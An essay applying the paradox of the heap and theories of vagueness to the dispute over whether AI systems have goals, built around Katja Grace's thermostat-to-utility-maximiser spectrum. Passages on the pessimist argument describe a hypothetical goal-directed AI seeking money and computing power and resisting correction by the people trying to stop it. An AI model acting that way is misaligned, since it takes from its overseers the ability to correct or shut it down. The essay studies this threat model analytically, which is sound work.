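# Sorites reasoning and the continuum fallacy in debates over whether AI has goals

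## Vague words, the paradox of the heap and the continuum fallacy

In debates about advanced AI, some people hold that AI systems have goals, and others hold that they have none. A third group argues that the question is empty because having goals is a matter of degree and nobody can say where it begins.

Pessimists, who think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI is high, usually argue partly from what an AI system with the wrong goals would do. Optimists, who think the risk is low, often reply that a machine has no goals in any sense that should worry anyone. If the third view is right and the word "goal" should be discarded, this dispute is pointless. But the argument for that view has the same form as a Greek puzzle from the fourth century BC about heaps of grain, and the reasoning in that puzzle would also imply that there are no heaps, bald men or old people. It therefore helps to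 know how vague words work, and which arguments about them fail, before discarding the word "goal".

### Borderline cases

"Bald" is a vague predicate, which means it has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases. A man with no hair on his head is bald, and a man with a thick head of hair is not. Some men in between are borderline cases, to whom the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts, including how many hairs they have.

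The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart, which has doubtful cases of its own. If these methods don't settle the question, the boy is a borderline case relative to them. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle it, and then the trouble probably lies in the concept of obesity. People sometimes conclude too early that a case is absolute. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, but someone who hasn't checked the anatomy may think it has no definite beginning. Similarly, an AI system that looks like a borderline case of having goals may be one that nobody has examined closely enough.

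If a ferry really is a borderline case of "seaworthy", a captain who insists that it is seaworthy claims more than the evidence allows, and so does a passenger who insists that it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that both parties to such a dispute should become agnostic. The third voice in the AI dispute can therefore reasonably hold that a particular system is a borderline case of having goals, and that people who are confident on either side should be less so. But that alone is no reason to call the word "goal" empty, or to doubt that it applies to other systems.

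The borderline region also has blurred edges. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say to the second when twilight begins. So a speaker cannot escape vagueness by replacing one sharp line with two and calling everything between them "unclear".

### The heap

The puzzle about grain turns these blurred edges into an argument for a false conclusion. In its compact form it has two premises.

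1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. For any number of grains, if that number does not make a heap, then one grain more does not make a heap either.
3. Therefore a million grains of wheat do not make a heap.

Since one grain does not make a heap (premise 1), premise 2 implies that two grains do not make a heap either. Applying premise 2 again gives the same result for three grains, and after 999,999 applications we conclude that a million grains do not make a heap. Each step follows an ordinary logical form (if A then B; A; therefore B) and looks harmless.

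A sorites argument moves by small, seemingly harmless steps from a clear case of a word to a clear non-case, or back. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes that the argument is usually attributed to Eubulides, a philosopher of the Megarian school, and that nobody knows why he came up with it. Sceptics later used it against the Stoics' claims to knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, it was originally a series of questions, such as whether one grain is a heap, whether two are, and so on. The person answering has to say yes eventually, but whichever grain prompts the yes will look like a silly place to change the answer.

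Premise 2, the tolerance premise, is that one small step along the series never changes whether the word applies. It works equally well in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in antiquity had already noticed that these arguments come in pairs, one by addition and one by subtraction. Anyone who relies on the tolerance premise can therefore conclude both that no number of grains makes a heap and that any number does. A speaker who uses the series in only one direction should give a reason for not using it in the other.

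According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sorites argument needs a series of cases ordered along some dimension that decides whether the word applies, as the number of hairs does for "bald". Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other. This last requirement is awkward for anyone who uses such a series to argue that a word is empty, because the argument requires both a clear case and a clear non-case.

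Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the mistake is in the tolerance premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates the logician George Boolos's observation that the premise is absurd even before anyone goes through the steps. For example, one version says that a human being who is a child on one day is still a child the next. This directly implies that if someone is a child at one day old, they are still a child at 36,500 days, or about a hundred years, which nobody believes.

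The puzzle persists because rejecting the premise is also hard to accept. In standard logic, if it is false that one day never makes a difference, then some single day does, which seems nearly as implausible. Theories of vagueness largely try to address this problem, whether by accepting sharp boundaries that nobody can discover or by revising the rules of truth for borderline cases. A few philosophers accept that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing. This position is unattractive, given how successfully people use such words every day, and it gives no special reason to single out "goal".

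### The continuum fallacy

People who recite the paradox of the heap do not normally conclude that heaps don't exist. The continuum fallacy occurs when someone reasons this way in earnest and wants the conclusion. They infer from the lack of a sharp boundary either that there is no real difference between the two ends or that the word means nothing. In *The Argument of the Beard*, the logician Douglas Walton (1996) found the fallacy, called "the beard", in nine logic textbooks, the oldest by Thouless in 1930. Thouless's example begins with a man who has one hair on his chin.

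The first mistaken conclusion is that the two ends of a continuum are not really different. If a bath warms by a tenth of a degree at a time, no single tenth turns it from comfortable to scalding, but a lukewarm bath is still very different from a scalding one because the small changes add up. One of the textbook accounts that Walton collects, by Beardsley, describes the fallacy as reasoning that a large difference of degree is not large because it consists of many small ones. By that reasoning, no walk is long, since every walk consists of steps. People are often right that a difference is "only a matter of degree", but this doesn't show that the difference is small.

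The conclusion about meaning fails for another reason, which is that a word without an exact boundary can still have clear cases. Suppose a sign asks motorists to drive slowly past a school, and the police stop a man for passing it at sixty miles an hour. He objects that nobody has fixed the speed at which "slowly" ends. He is right, but sixty is clearly not slow, and the lack of a boundary somewhere around twenty or twenty-five doesn't change that. Thouless gave a political example, in which someone attacks the distinction between workers and capitalists by asking whether a working man with 25 pounds in the bank is a capitalist. The question is fair, but it does not show that there is no difference between a mill owner and his weavers, or that the word "capitalist" has no use.

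Walton adds that asking for more precision is normally a proper move in a discussion. It becomes a trick when the questioner will accept no answer, rejecting a vague criterion as too vague and then an exact one as arbitrary. These complaints are different. A pass mark of 60 is exact, but a student with 59 may well call it arbitrary, and in a sense it is. Universities need a pass mark, but no fact determines exactly where it should be. Choosing one is a precisification, an admissible way of making a vague word exact, for instance by fixing a cut-off. A pass mark of 58 or 62 would also have been admissible, but 3 would not. Since no precisification is what the word meant all along, it is sensible to judge one by how simple it is, how well it respects the clear cases, and how useful it is.

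In *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2013) accepts that some theories fall in a twilight zone, belonging to neither science nor pseudoscience, but argues that the distinction requires only clear instances of both. This seems right as far as it goes. But Boudry also thinks that some distinctions between neighbours are hardly worth drawing, and he compares separating science from philosophy to separating the flour from the sugar in a piece of cake. Clear cases at both ends make a word usable, but whether it is worth using depends on what consequences the difference has.

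Boudry's title refers to a story about the Norse god Loki. In the *Prose Edda*, a medieval Icelandic handbook of myth and poetry, Loki bets his head that the dwarf Sindri cannot make three treasures as good as those of some other dwarfs. The gods decide that Sindri has won, and his brother Brokkr comes for the head. Loki says that Brokkr may have the head but not the neck. In Boudry's retelling, the two sides then argue over where the neck ends. Some parts plainly belong to the head and others to the neck, but they never agree about the rest, so Loki keeps both. "Loki's wager" has come to mean the unreasonable insistence that nobody can define a term, so nobody may discuss it.

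The old text contains no such debate about anatomy. Instead, Brokkr takes an awl and sews up Loki's lips. This answer is better than the debate because lips are part of the head wherever the neck begins, so Brokkr could collect something on his bet without settling the border.

Identifying the continuum fallacy answers one bad objection to the word "goal", but it doesn't show whether any AI system has goals. That depends on facts about the system.

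### Faults that resemble vagueness

Several other things go wrong in arguments about words and degrees, and people tend to lump them together with vagueness, although the cures differ.

A word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of "child", which can mean anybody's offspring or a young person. Switching between the two meanings produces a bad argument: no child should work, every person is someone's child, so nobody should work. A speaker can remove ambiguity by saying which meaning is intended, but this doesn't remove vagueness. Even when "child" means a young person, seventeen-year-olds are borderline cases, and a speaker can't make the ordinary word stop at eighteen just by intending it to. Most words are both ambiguous and vague, and "goal" is probably one of them. It can mean a result that a system's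 behaviour steers towards or a result that somebody consciously wants, and each meaning has its own borderline cases.

A false dilemma is close to the reverse of the continuum fallacy. The speaker ignores the cases in between, as when someone says that a loaf is stale because it is not perfectly fresh. Someone who argues that an AI system either wants things exactly as a person does or is as inert as a hammer makes the same mistake. But people can also reach a false dilemma by starting from the continuum. They say that any line between fresh and stale would be arbitrary, and then call yesterday's loaf completely fresh or completely stale.

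A causal slippery slope argument is a prediction that one event will bring on the next. Walton reproduces a textbook example in which the government runs the post office, then takes over electric power and the telephones, and finally owns the farms and department stores. This resembles a sorites argument because it has a first step and no obvious stopping place, but the way to test it is to look at how governments behave. Plenty of countries have had a state post office for a century or more without nationalising the department stores, which no theory of vagueness could have established. Someone who warns that slightly more independent AI systems will lead to much more independent ones is also making a prediction, and dismissing the warning as a sorites argument doesn't answer it.

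I think the shifting standard does the most damage in disputes about AI and is the hardest fault to see because each sentence in it can be true. An argument has this fault when it uses a word with a low standard in a premise and a high standard in the conclusion, or the reverse. For example, someone might argue that anyone who has driven for a year is an experienced driver, that experienced drivers can handle black ice, and that my cousin, who passed her test thirteen months ago, can therefore handle black ice.

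If "experienced" requires one year, the first premise is true and the second is false. If it requires ten years and several bad winters, the second may be true, but the first is false. Either standard is a fair way to make the word precise, so the switch between them goes unnoticed.

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) named a related manoeuvre the "motte and bailey", after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend. The motte is a dank stone tower where the owners shelter until attackers give up, before returning to the land. Similarly, some people hold an exciting doctrine while nobody objects and retreat to a dull, safe one when somebody does. One of Shackel's examples is Berger and Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality*, whose title suggests that reality itself is constructed, although they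 remark early on that they mean the construction of belief. That retreat depends on ambiguity because it switches between two meanings. With a vague word, a speaker can make the same retreat while keeping a single meaning, by lowering the standard for applying the word.

Both sides of the AI dispute can shift between meanings of "goals". A pessimist can defend the claim that AI systems have goals using a standard that even a thermostat meets, then draw conclusions that hold only for a determined schemer. An optimist can reject the claim by requiring conscious desire, then conclude that no AI system will persist at anything.

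### What "goal" means in arguments about AI risk

In these arguments, "goal" usually means an outcome that a system tends to bring about by adjusting its behaviour as circumstances change. The system need not feel anything or be able to name the outcome. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system brings about some outcome across varied circumstances and despite obstacles. A ball rolling downhill stops in the first hollow it meets. A dog chasing the ball goes round a fence, and if it meets a second fence, it looks for a gap. A locked door stops the dog, but its owner would go and find the key.

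Baldness depends more or less on hair alone, but goal-directedness can increase in several ways. A system may overcome a wider range of obstacles, plan further ahead, or succeed in more varied settings, and these need not increase together. A chess program can overcome nearly any resistance on the board but does nothing about a person who pulls out the plug, so there may be no single answer to whether it is more goal-directed than a mouse. A series of systems with no obvious point at which goals begin, such as the spectrum that the AI researcher Katja Grace has described, therefore depends on someone's choice of how to order the systems.

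In its simplest form, the pessimist's argument begins with the good commercial reasons developers have to build systems that get things done over long periods without help. Training may leave such a system steering towards an outcome that its developers did not intend. For a great many outcomes, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, has money and computing power, and avoids correction. The pessimist concludes that a capable enough system would work against people who tried to stop it, and might win.

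Goal-directedness would explain why a system that has made a mistake also resists correction. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula produces wrong totals until someone repairs it, but it does nothing to hinder the repair. Machines without goals can kill people, as a runaway train does, but the train does not look for another track when the signalman closes the first. The pessimist's argument requires a system that does something like looking for another track.

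The pessimist's argument requires an AI system to have enough goal-directedness, of the relevant kind, to treat human correction as one more obstacle. Agreeing that thermostats have goals would not help the pessimist, because a thermostat compensates for an open window and very little else. An optimist who proves that a system feels nothing has not refuted any step of the argument, since none of them mentions conscious desire. The optimist can instead deny that AI systems will be goal-directed enough, or can grant that they will be and attack another step, for example by arguing that developers will get the outcomes right.

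An argument about whether AI has goals is best checked in four steps. The first is to identify the word being used, because "goal", "want", "drive" and "alive" have different clear cases, and a point about one may not carry over to another. The second is to identify which systems the speaker compares and along what dimension. The third is to check whether the speaker keeps the same standard for the word when applying it and when drawing the conclusion. The fourth is to work out what else the argument commits the speaker to. Someone who argues that AI systems have no goals because no sharp line divides them from thermostats has to explain why the same small steps, continued in the other direction, do not show that human planners have no goals either.

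## From thermostat to utility maximiser: Katja Grace's spectrum as a sorites argument

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary thermostat and improves it in small steps. The next version has a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, and the one after that perhaps also controls the windows intelligently. After a lot more work, the result might be a system that skilfully finds and takes any well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees. It might upgrade the house, buy research and development, influence the surrounding culture and build a vast mining empire.

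The utility maximiser, at the far end of this spectrum, is an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value on one fixed scale. A person who likes a warm room turns up the heating and then moves on to something else. A utility maximiser whose scale measured only the room's temperature would never move on, because it could always make the right temperature a little more certain, for example by owning the fuel supply. It would therefore have a reason to control anything that might help. Grace points out that this can bring maximisers into conflict even when their aims look compatible. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would suit them both, but they will compete if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

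### Pseudo-agents

No physical system reaches the far end of the spectrum, because always finding the action that ranks best on a fixed scale takes more computation than any real system can perform. Grace uses the word "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards particular goals without being utility maximisers, and she counts humans as pseudo-agents at best. She thinks humans may not be very far along the spectrum, although they resemble maximisers enough to be alarming.

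She also describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome much more likely but act less like maximisers than humans do. They neither look for new ways to bring about the outcome nor modify themselves to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough of these rules, it might tidy a house reliably. But if its owners moved to a houseboat, nobody should expect it to work out how to tidy that, and none of its reflexes would lead it to think about improving itself.

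Grace's terms don't mark a point where goals begin. "Utility maximiser" is exact, but nobody could build one. "Pseudo-agent" covers most of the spectrum, including both thermostats and people. "Weak pseudo-agent" is vague, because it means something that acts less like a maximiser than humans do, and a machine may be a borderline case.

Grace calls goal-directedness "a vague concept", but she does not argue that talk of goals is meaningless. Part of her complaint is that the term is ambiguous, because people who expect market forces to produce goal-directed AI may not mean the same thing as people who predict a drive to control the universe. She uses the spectrum to ask how far along it AI systems will go, which makes sense only if the positions on it differ. Concluding from the spectrum that "AI systems have goals" is an empty claim requires a further premise, most obviously the tolerance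 premise.

### The argument in both directions

Grace names only a few points on the spectrum, with a big gap between opening a window and running a mine, but a sorites argument needs a series of small steps. We can construct one from 101 imaginary systems that each keep a room at 68 degrees. System 0 is a human householder who checks the forecast, orders oil before the winter price rise and gets quotes for insulation. If the builder goes bankrupt, she finds another. System 100 is an ordinary thermostat. Each system after the householder copes with slightly fewer obstacles than the one before. System 1 might do everything she does except ask the neighbours to recommend a builder, while system 97 might only run the boiler and open a window.

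This assumes that a single ordering makes sense, which Grace doubts, since a tendency to make oneself more coherent may be different from consistency in judging options. The series also needs a fixed standard for "has goals". Here it means having goals of the kind a human planner has, which involves steering towards an outcome in many different circumstances and finding another way when something blocks the first. By that standard, the householder clearly has goals and the thermostat clearly does not. Someone who thinks that even a thermostat has a goal, in some weaker sense, can extend the series down to a rock and make the same arguments.

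Starting from the householder, the argument goes as follows.

1. System 0 has goals.
2. For any number n from 0 to 99, if system n has goals, then system n+1 has goals.
3. Therefore system 100, the thermostat, has goals like a human planner's.

Starting from the thermostat, it goes the other way.

1. System 100 has no goals.
2. For any number n from 0 to 99, if system n+1 has no goals, then system n has no goals.
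3. Therefore system 0, the human householder, has no goals.

In standard logic, the two arguments' versions of premise 2 are equivalent, in the same way that "if it rained, the grass is wet" is equivalent to "if the grass is not wet, it did not rain". A person who accepts one version therefore accepts the other, and must conclude that either everything in the series has goals or nothing does.

So three claims cannot all be true: the householder has goals, the thermostat has none of that kind, and no single step between them makes a difference. People have excellent evidence for the first two, because they have watched other people replace bankrupt builders and have never seen a thermostat do anything similar. The third is the sensible one to give up, because its support is much weaker and rests only on each step looking small.

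The symmetry does not strictly force this choice, because somebody could keep the tolerance premise and deny that the householder has goals. But they would need a reason to prefer that conclusion to the opposite one, and the series can't supply it because it supports both equally well. If their reason is, say, that real goals require an immortal soul, then their conclusion depends entirely on that claim, and the hundred small steps add no support.

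People in the AI dispute usually stop partway along the series. Suppose an AI system is number 40. An optimist starts from the thermostat and concludes after sixty steps that the system has no goals. Forty more steps of the same reasoning would lead him to conclude that he has none either. A pessimist starts from the householder and concludes after forty steps that the system has goals like hers. Sixty more steps would lead to the same conclusion about the thermostat. Either conclusion about the AI system might be true, but neither speaker has given a good reason for it, because each relies on a premise they would reject if the argument continued.

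There may be a natural dividing line that nobody has noticed, just as a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends. One candidate is the first system that compares possible actions by their likely results instead of following fixed rules. But this candidate has borderline cases too, since a system can compare two actions or two thousand, look a minute or a year ahead, and compare actions when controlling the windows but not the boiler.

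Without such a line, rejecting the tolerance premise is as awkward here as it was for childhood, because it means that a single step makes the difference. Some system must have goals while its neighbour, which differs only in never phoning the plumber back, has none. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, lists three questions for anyone who rejects the premise. Must there be a sharp boundary and, if not, how should logic change? Why can't anyone say which step crosses it? And why did the premise seem true? The main theories of vagueness differ in which of these questions they answer well.

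### A hidden line

The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts the sharp boundary. According to his theory, epistemicism, "system n has goals" is either true or false for every n, and there is a last system that has goals, but nobody can find out which it is. *Précis of "Vagueness"*, his summary of his book, describes borderline statements as true or false in a way that we cannot know. On this view, the tolerance premise is false and standard logic needs no revision.

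Williamson explains the ignorance by a margin for error, meaning that a person can know a system has goals only if its near neighbours have them too. Suppose that system 43 is the last one with goals. Someone who says that it has goals is right, but they can hardly tell it apart from system 44, and would probably have said the same about that one and been wrong. Because they were right by luck, they did not know that system 43 has goals. Knowledge therefore stops somewhat before the boundary, which is why people can be sure about the householder and unsure about system 43.

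On Williamson's view, the boundary would fall at 43 because of the whole pattern of how people use the word, which fixes the boundary in some way too complicated to trace. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Most speakers have never thought about a machine like system 43, and those who have may be evenly split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the sorites paradox adds that the rule leading from use to boundary would have to be unknowable as well, because we could check a proposed rule only by seeing whether it gave the right boundary. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, argue that Williamson's theory does not adequately explain our ignorance about borderline cases.

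The philosopher Hartry Field has the simpler worry that no rational man can fear he has just passed the threshold into being old. It would be similarly odd to worry that a particular software update had given a heating system goals. An epistemicist can reply that if the householder has goals and the thermostat doesn't, someone who makes a separate bet at each of the hundred steps that the boundary is not there must lose one of the bets. So they should give each step some small chance of being the boundary. This is a good reply to people who agree that each bet has a winner, but many of Williamson's opponents deny that.

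Graff's question about why the premise seems true is harder for epistemicists. People who look at the series of heating systems believe, of each step, that goals don't end there, and ignorance alone wouldn't produce that belief. Someone who can't count the crowd in a stadium, for example, doesn't believe of each possible number that it is wrong.

### Many acceptable lines

A supervaluationist denies that usage fixes a single boundary for "has goals". The term has many admissible precisifications, or ways of making it exact, and nothing in its meaning favours one over the others. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine gave the classic version of this theory in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975).

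Suppose the last system with goals could acceptably be any from 30 to 70, which gives 41 precisifications. Systems 0 to 30 have goals on every precisification, so it is true that they have goals. Systems 71 to 100 have goals on none, so it is false that they do. Systems 31 to 70 have goals on some but not others, so it is neither true nor false that they do.

The theory also sensibly counts some statements about systems 49 and 50 as true, even though it is unsettled whether either system has goals. System 49 copes with more obstacles than system 50, so any precisification that counts system 50 as having goals also counts system 49 as having them. "If system 50 has goals, so does system 49" is therefore true. "Either system 50 has goals or it doesn't" is also true, because every precisification counts system 50 either as having goals or as lacking them.

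The tolerance premise is false, because every precisification of "has goals" has a last system with goals, and the next system has none. But the location of that step varies between precisifications. So it is true that some step takes us from goals to no goals, but not true of any particular step that it does so. Supervaluationists say that a sharp boundary would require a particular step of which this is true.

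Critics find this evasive, because a supervaluationist says that some system is the last with goals but doesn't accept that there is an answer to which one. A teacher who says that one of the pupils broke the window normally accepts that a particular pupil did it, even if she can't find out which. Fine suggested that people are drawn to the tolerance premise partly because the cutoff is arbitrary, like the straw that breaks a camel's back. Graff replies that people happily accept that some straw breaks the camel's back, so arbitrariness can't explain why they deny that any step takes away a system's goals.

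Another problem is that the middle group has no clear edges. There seems to be no reason why the admissible boundaries should start at 30 rather than 29 or 31. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. A supervaluationist can accept that "admissible" is vague, but then the theory's definition of truth is vague as well, and Williamson argues that truth defined this way lacks properties that truth should have.

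Fine later gave up supervaluationism for an approach on which vagueness belongs to a range of cases, not to any single case. On this view, a person asked about each heating system in turn must suspend judgement somewhere in the series, but they need not do so about any particular system.

### Degrees of truth

In the supervaluationist example, systems 31 and 70 get the same verdict, although system 31 is a much better candidate for having goals. Degree theorists try to account for this difference by holding that statements can be true to any degree between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). The degree to which "system n has goals" is true could then fall steadily along the series, from 1 for the householder to 0.99 for system 1, 0.5 for system 50 and 0 for the thermostat.

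To assess the sorites argument, a degree theorist also needs a rule for "if" statements. A standard one comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If B is at least as true as A, then "if A then B" is completely true. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the drop in degree of truth from A to B.

The degree of truth drops by 0.01 at each step, so each of the hundred conditionals is true to degree 0.99. The argument begins with a completely true statement about the householder and uses only conditionals that are almost completely true, but the drops add up to 1 over the hundred steps, so the conclusion that the thermostat has goals is true to degree 0.

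Where the argument goes wrong depends on what counts as valid reasoning. If a valid argument only has to lead from completely true premises to a completely true conclusion, this one is valid, and its fault is that the conditionals are not completely true. The philosopher Kenton Machina proposed a stricter test, under which the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise. The argument fails this test very early. "System 1 has goals" and "if system 1 has goals, then system 2 has goals" are both true to degree 0.99, but "system 2 has goals" is true only to degree 0.98. So for Machina, even the basic pattern "if A then B; A; therefore B" can produce a conclusion less true than either premise.

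On Łukasiewicz's rules, a general statement is as true as its least true instance, so the tolerance premise is true to degree 0.99. This suggests that people believe the premise because it is nearly true and they round up. But without a proper account of what degrees of truth are, Graff sees no reason to expect people to mistake a high degree for the highest.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith defines a word as vague when applying it to two very similar things always gives results that are very similar in truth, as Williams (2011) explains in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book on vagueness. This is an attractive substitute for the tolerance premise. People who insist that one small step can't matter may be half remembering the correct claim that one small step can't matter much. Unlike the tolerance premise, this weaker principle doesn't lead from the householder to the thermostat,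 because many small differences can add up to a large one.

Degree theories have trouble with compound statements. The usual rule is that "A and B" is as true as the less true of A and B. "System 50 has goals and system 50 does not have goals" is then true to degree 0.5, although it contradicts itself. "System 51 has goals and system 50 does not" is true to degree 0.49, although system 51 is less goal-directed and could not have goals if system 50 lacked them. Williams admires Smith's book but finds half-true contradictions implausible.

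Higher-order vagueness also returns, because the theory draws an exact line between every degree and the next. It is hard to believe that goals end precisely at system 43, and not much easier to believe that system 43 has goals to degree exactly 0.57. Smith replies that there are many acceptable assignments of degrees and no single correct one, which brings back something like the supervaluationist's many precisifications. A single scale also assumes that any two systems can be ranked, which is doubtful if goal-directedness has several dimensions.

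### Shortfalls that add up

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington keeps the numbers but combines them as if they were probabilities. She calls them "verities" and describes them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if speakers decided to count A as definitely true. Keefe (2021) sets out this theory in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* in order to criticise it.

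This rule gives the contradictions the correct verity. "System 51 has goals and system 50 does not" has a verity of 0, because speakers who decided to count system 51 as having goals would have to count system 50 as having them too.

Each premise of the sorites argument can take the form "not (system n has goals and system n+1 does not)". The verity of "system 50 has goals" is 0.5, and that of "system 51 has goals" is 0.49. If speakers counted the first as definitely true, the verity of the second would rise to 0.49 divided by 0.5, or 0.98, and "system 51 does not have goals" would have a verity of 0.02. The claim that system 50 has goals and system 51 does not therefore has a verity of 0.5 times 0.02, or 0.01. The premise is the negation of that claim, so its verity is 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.99 for all hundred premises.

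Each of these hundred premises therefore falls short of clear truth by 0.01, while the premise about the householder doesn't fall short at all. Edgington shows that the conclusion of a valid argument can't fall short by more than its premises do in total. Here the total is 1, which is just enough to allow a completely false conclusion. So the argument is valid and every premise is clearly true or nearly so, but the conclusion that a thermostat has goals is clearly false.

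By the same rule, reasoning in small steps is safe when there are only a few of them. Five steps from the householder can lose at most 0.05 in truth, so it is still nearly true that system 5 has goals. Someone who argues that a machine has goals because it is almost exactly like a human planner therefore has a reasonably good argument. Each further machine they add to the chain weakens the argument by an amount they could in principle calculate.

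The form of the premises matters. The table below gives the value of four ways of saying that a step from A to B makes no difference, where A is "system n has goals" and B is "system n+1 has goals".

| Step | Łukasiewicz: if A then B | Usual degree rules: not A, or B | Edgington: not (A and not B) | Edgington: B, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50 to 51 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
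| 98 to 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 99 to 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

To an ordinary speaker, all of these steps look equally harmless. But on the usual degree rules, "not A, or B" is only half true in the middle of the series. Smith locates the fault there because he allows people to reason only from premises that are more than half true. If the premises take the form "B, given A", most have a verity close to 1, but the last has a verity of 0, because counting system 99 as having goals would give no support for counting the thermostat as having them. Only Łukasiewicz's conditional and Edgington's negated conjunction spread the loss evenly across the steps.

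Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from or why they should behave like probabilities, and try to derive verities from how our concepts relate to each other. A simpler approach, close to one that Williams recommends, is to count precisifications. Imagine a hundred equally good boundaries, one at each step. System 50 has goals on fifty of them, so the claim that it has goals gets a verity of 0.5. Goals end exactly at system 50 on only one, so the claim that they end there gets 0.01.

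This picture also brings out Keefe's main objection. The tolerance premise, as a single claim about all the steps, is false whichever of the hundred boundaries is chosen, so its verity is 0. Near-truth therefore can't explain why people find it compelling. Edgington regards the long argument with a hundred separate premises as the basic one, but Keefe doubts that people first come to believe the separate steps and then generalise. Hardly anyone has considered the step from system 62 to system 63. People think that so small a change is never enough to give a machine goals or take them away, and that is a reason for believing the general claim directly.

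Keefe compares this with the paradox of the preface. A careful author believes each sentence in her book but admits in the preface that there is probably a mistake somewhere. Small doubts about each sentence add up to a large doubt about the whole, much as Edgington's shortfalls do. But the author does not believe that all of her sentences are right, whereas people who meet the sorites argument tend to believe that all of its steps are harmless.

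### Standards that move

Contextualists focus on why the tolerance premise seems true. They note that people apply vague words by different standards on different occasions. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, imagines a casting agent who turns an actor away on Monday for not being bald, because the part is Yul Brynner, who had no hair at all. On Tuesday the part is Mikhail Gorbachev, and she tells the same actor, without contradicting herself, that at least he is bald.

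These standards can vary only within limits. Whatever someone's purposes are, a clear afternoon sky counts as blue and the sun never counts as green. Presumably every reasonable standard for "has goals" includes the householder and, in the sense used here, excludes the thermostat. System 45 falls between them, so a safety inspector deciding which machines to watch may truly say that it has goals, while an engineer looking for something to replace the householder may truly say that it has none.

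Graff adds that when the similarity between two things stands out, a speaker must treat them alike. In her example, an art collector who keeps her red paintings in one room and her orange ones in another receives a canvas that shades from red to orange. If the collector cuts it in two without much thought, she can hang the pieces and truly say that the red is in one room and the orange in the other. If she stares at the canvas looking for the right place to cut, she will never find it, because the colours on either side of any place she considers are too alike to separate.

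On this view, some step in the series separates the systems with goals from those without, but it is never the step someone is examining, because examining a step moves the boundary elsewhere. This answers two of Graff's questions. It explains why people can't find the boundary, and why they believe the tolerance premise even though it is false, since each step satisfies the premise while they are considering it.

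Diana Raffman's account describes a person who judges each system in the series in turn. This person might say that systems 0 to 47 have goals and then switch at system 48. Her outlook changes at that moment, so she would now also deny goals to system 47, which she had just accepted. She never treats the two neighbours differently within the same frame of mind. If she then goes back towards the householder, she should keep saying "no" for a while to systems that she had called goal-directed on the way out. Raffman and two psychologists tested for this lag in an experiment and found it.

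The main objection is that someone can state the argument so that the standard stays fixed. The philosopher Jason Stanley's version, applied here, would run "if that one has goals then that one does too, and if that one does, then that one does too", and so on. The phrase "has goals" occurs only once, so it seems that its standard cannot change along the way. Raffman replies that speakers can say "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard for "big" changes although the word is not repeated. A second difficulty is that the paradox is about heating systems, not the people who look at them. The premises are true or false even if nobody works through them, so a theory about shifts of attention may explain only why they are tempting.

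Raffman's later theory does not rely on the shifts. She holds that even in a single context there are many equally permissible places to stop applying a vague word. One competent speaker may stop at system 44 and another at system 52, and neither is mistaken. But a speaker must use the word in the same way throughout an argument, and each way of using it has a stopping place, so the tolerance premise is false on each of them. This requirement also rules out shifting the standard partway through the argument.

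### If nothing has goals

Epistemicists, supervaluationists, degree theorists and contextualists all agree that the householder has goals and that the thermostat has none of that kind. They disagree about system 50. Epistemicists hold that it either has goals or lacks them, but nobody can discover which. Supervaluationists hold that "system 50 has goals" is neither true nor false, degree theorists that it is true to degree 0.5, and contextualists that its truth depends on the speaker's standard. None of them accepts the tolerance premise as completely true. So none of these theories supports the argument that "AI systems have goals" is meaningless because there is no sharp line, and someone who makes that argument has to turn to nihilism.

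The philosopher Peter Unger defended this position in *Why There Are No People* (1979). He invents the word "nacknick" for an oddly shaped object that he puts in front of the reader. He stipulates that anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, and anything that differs substantially is not. These rules contradict each other, because a long enough chain of minute differences leads from the original object to something that is definitely not a nacknick. Nothing can satisfy contradictory rules, so there are no nacknicks. Unger argues that "stone", "tall man" and "person" work the same way, so there are no stones, tall men or people.

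If "has goals" is another such word, then "system n has goals" is false for every n, including the householder. The tolerance premise is true, but only because no system has goals. The argument that starts from the thermostat is then sound, but the one that starts from the householder fails because its first premise, that the householder has goals, is false.

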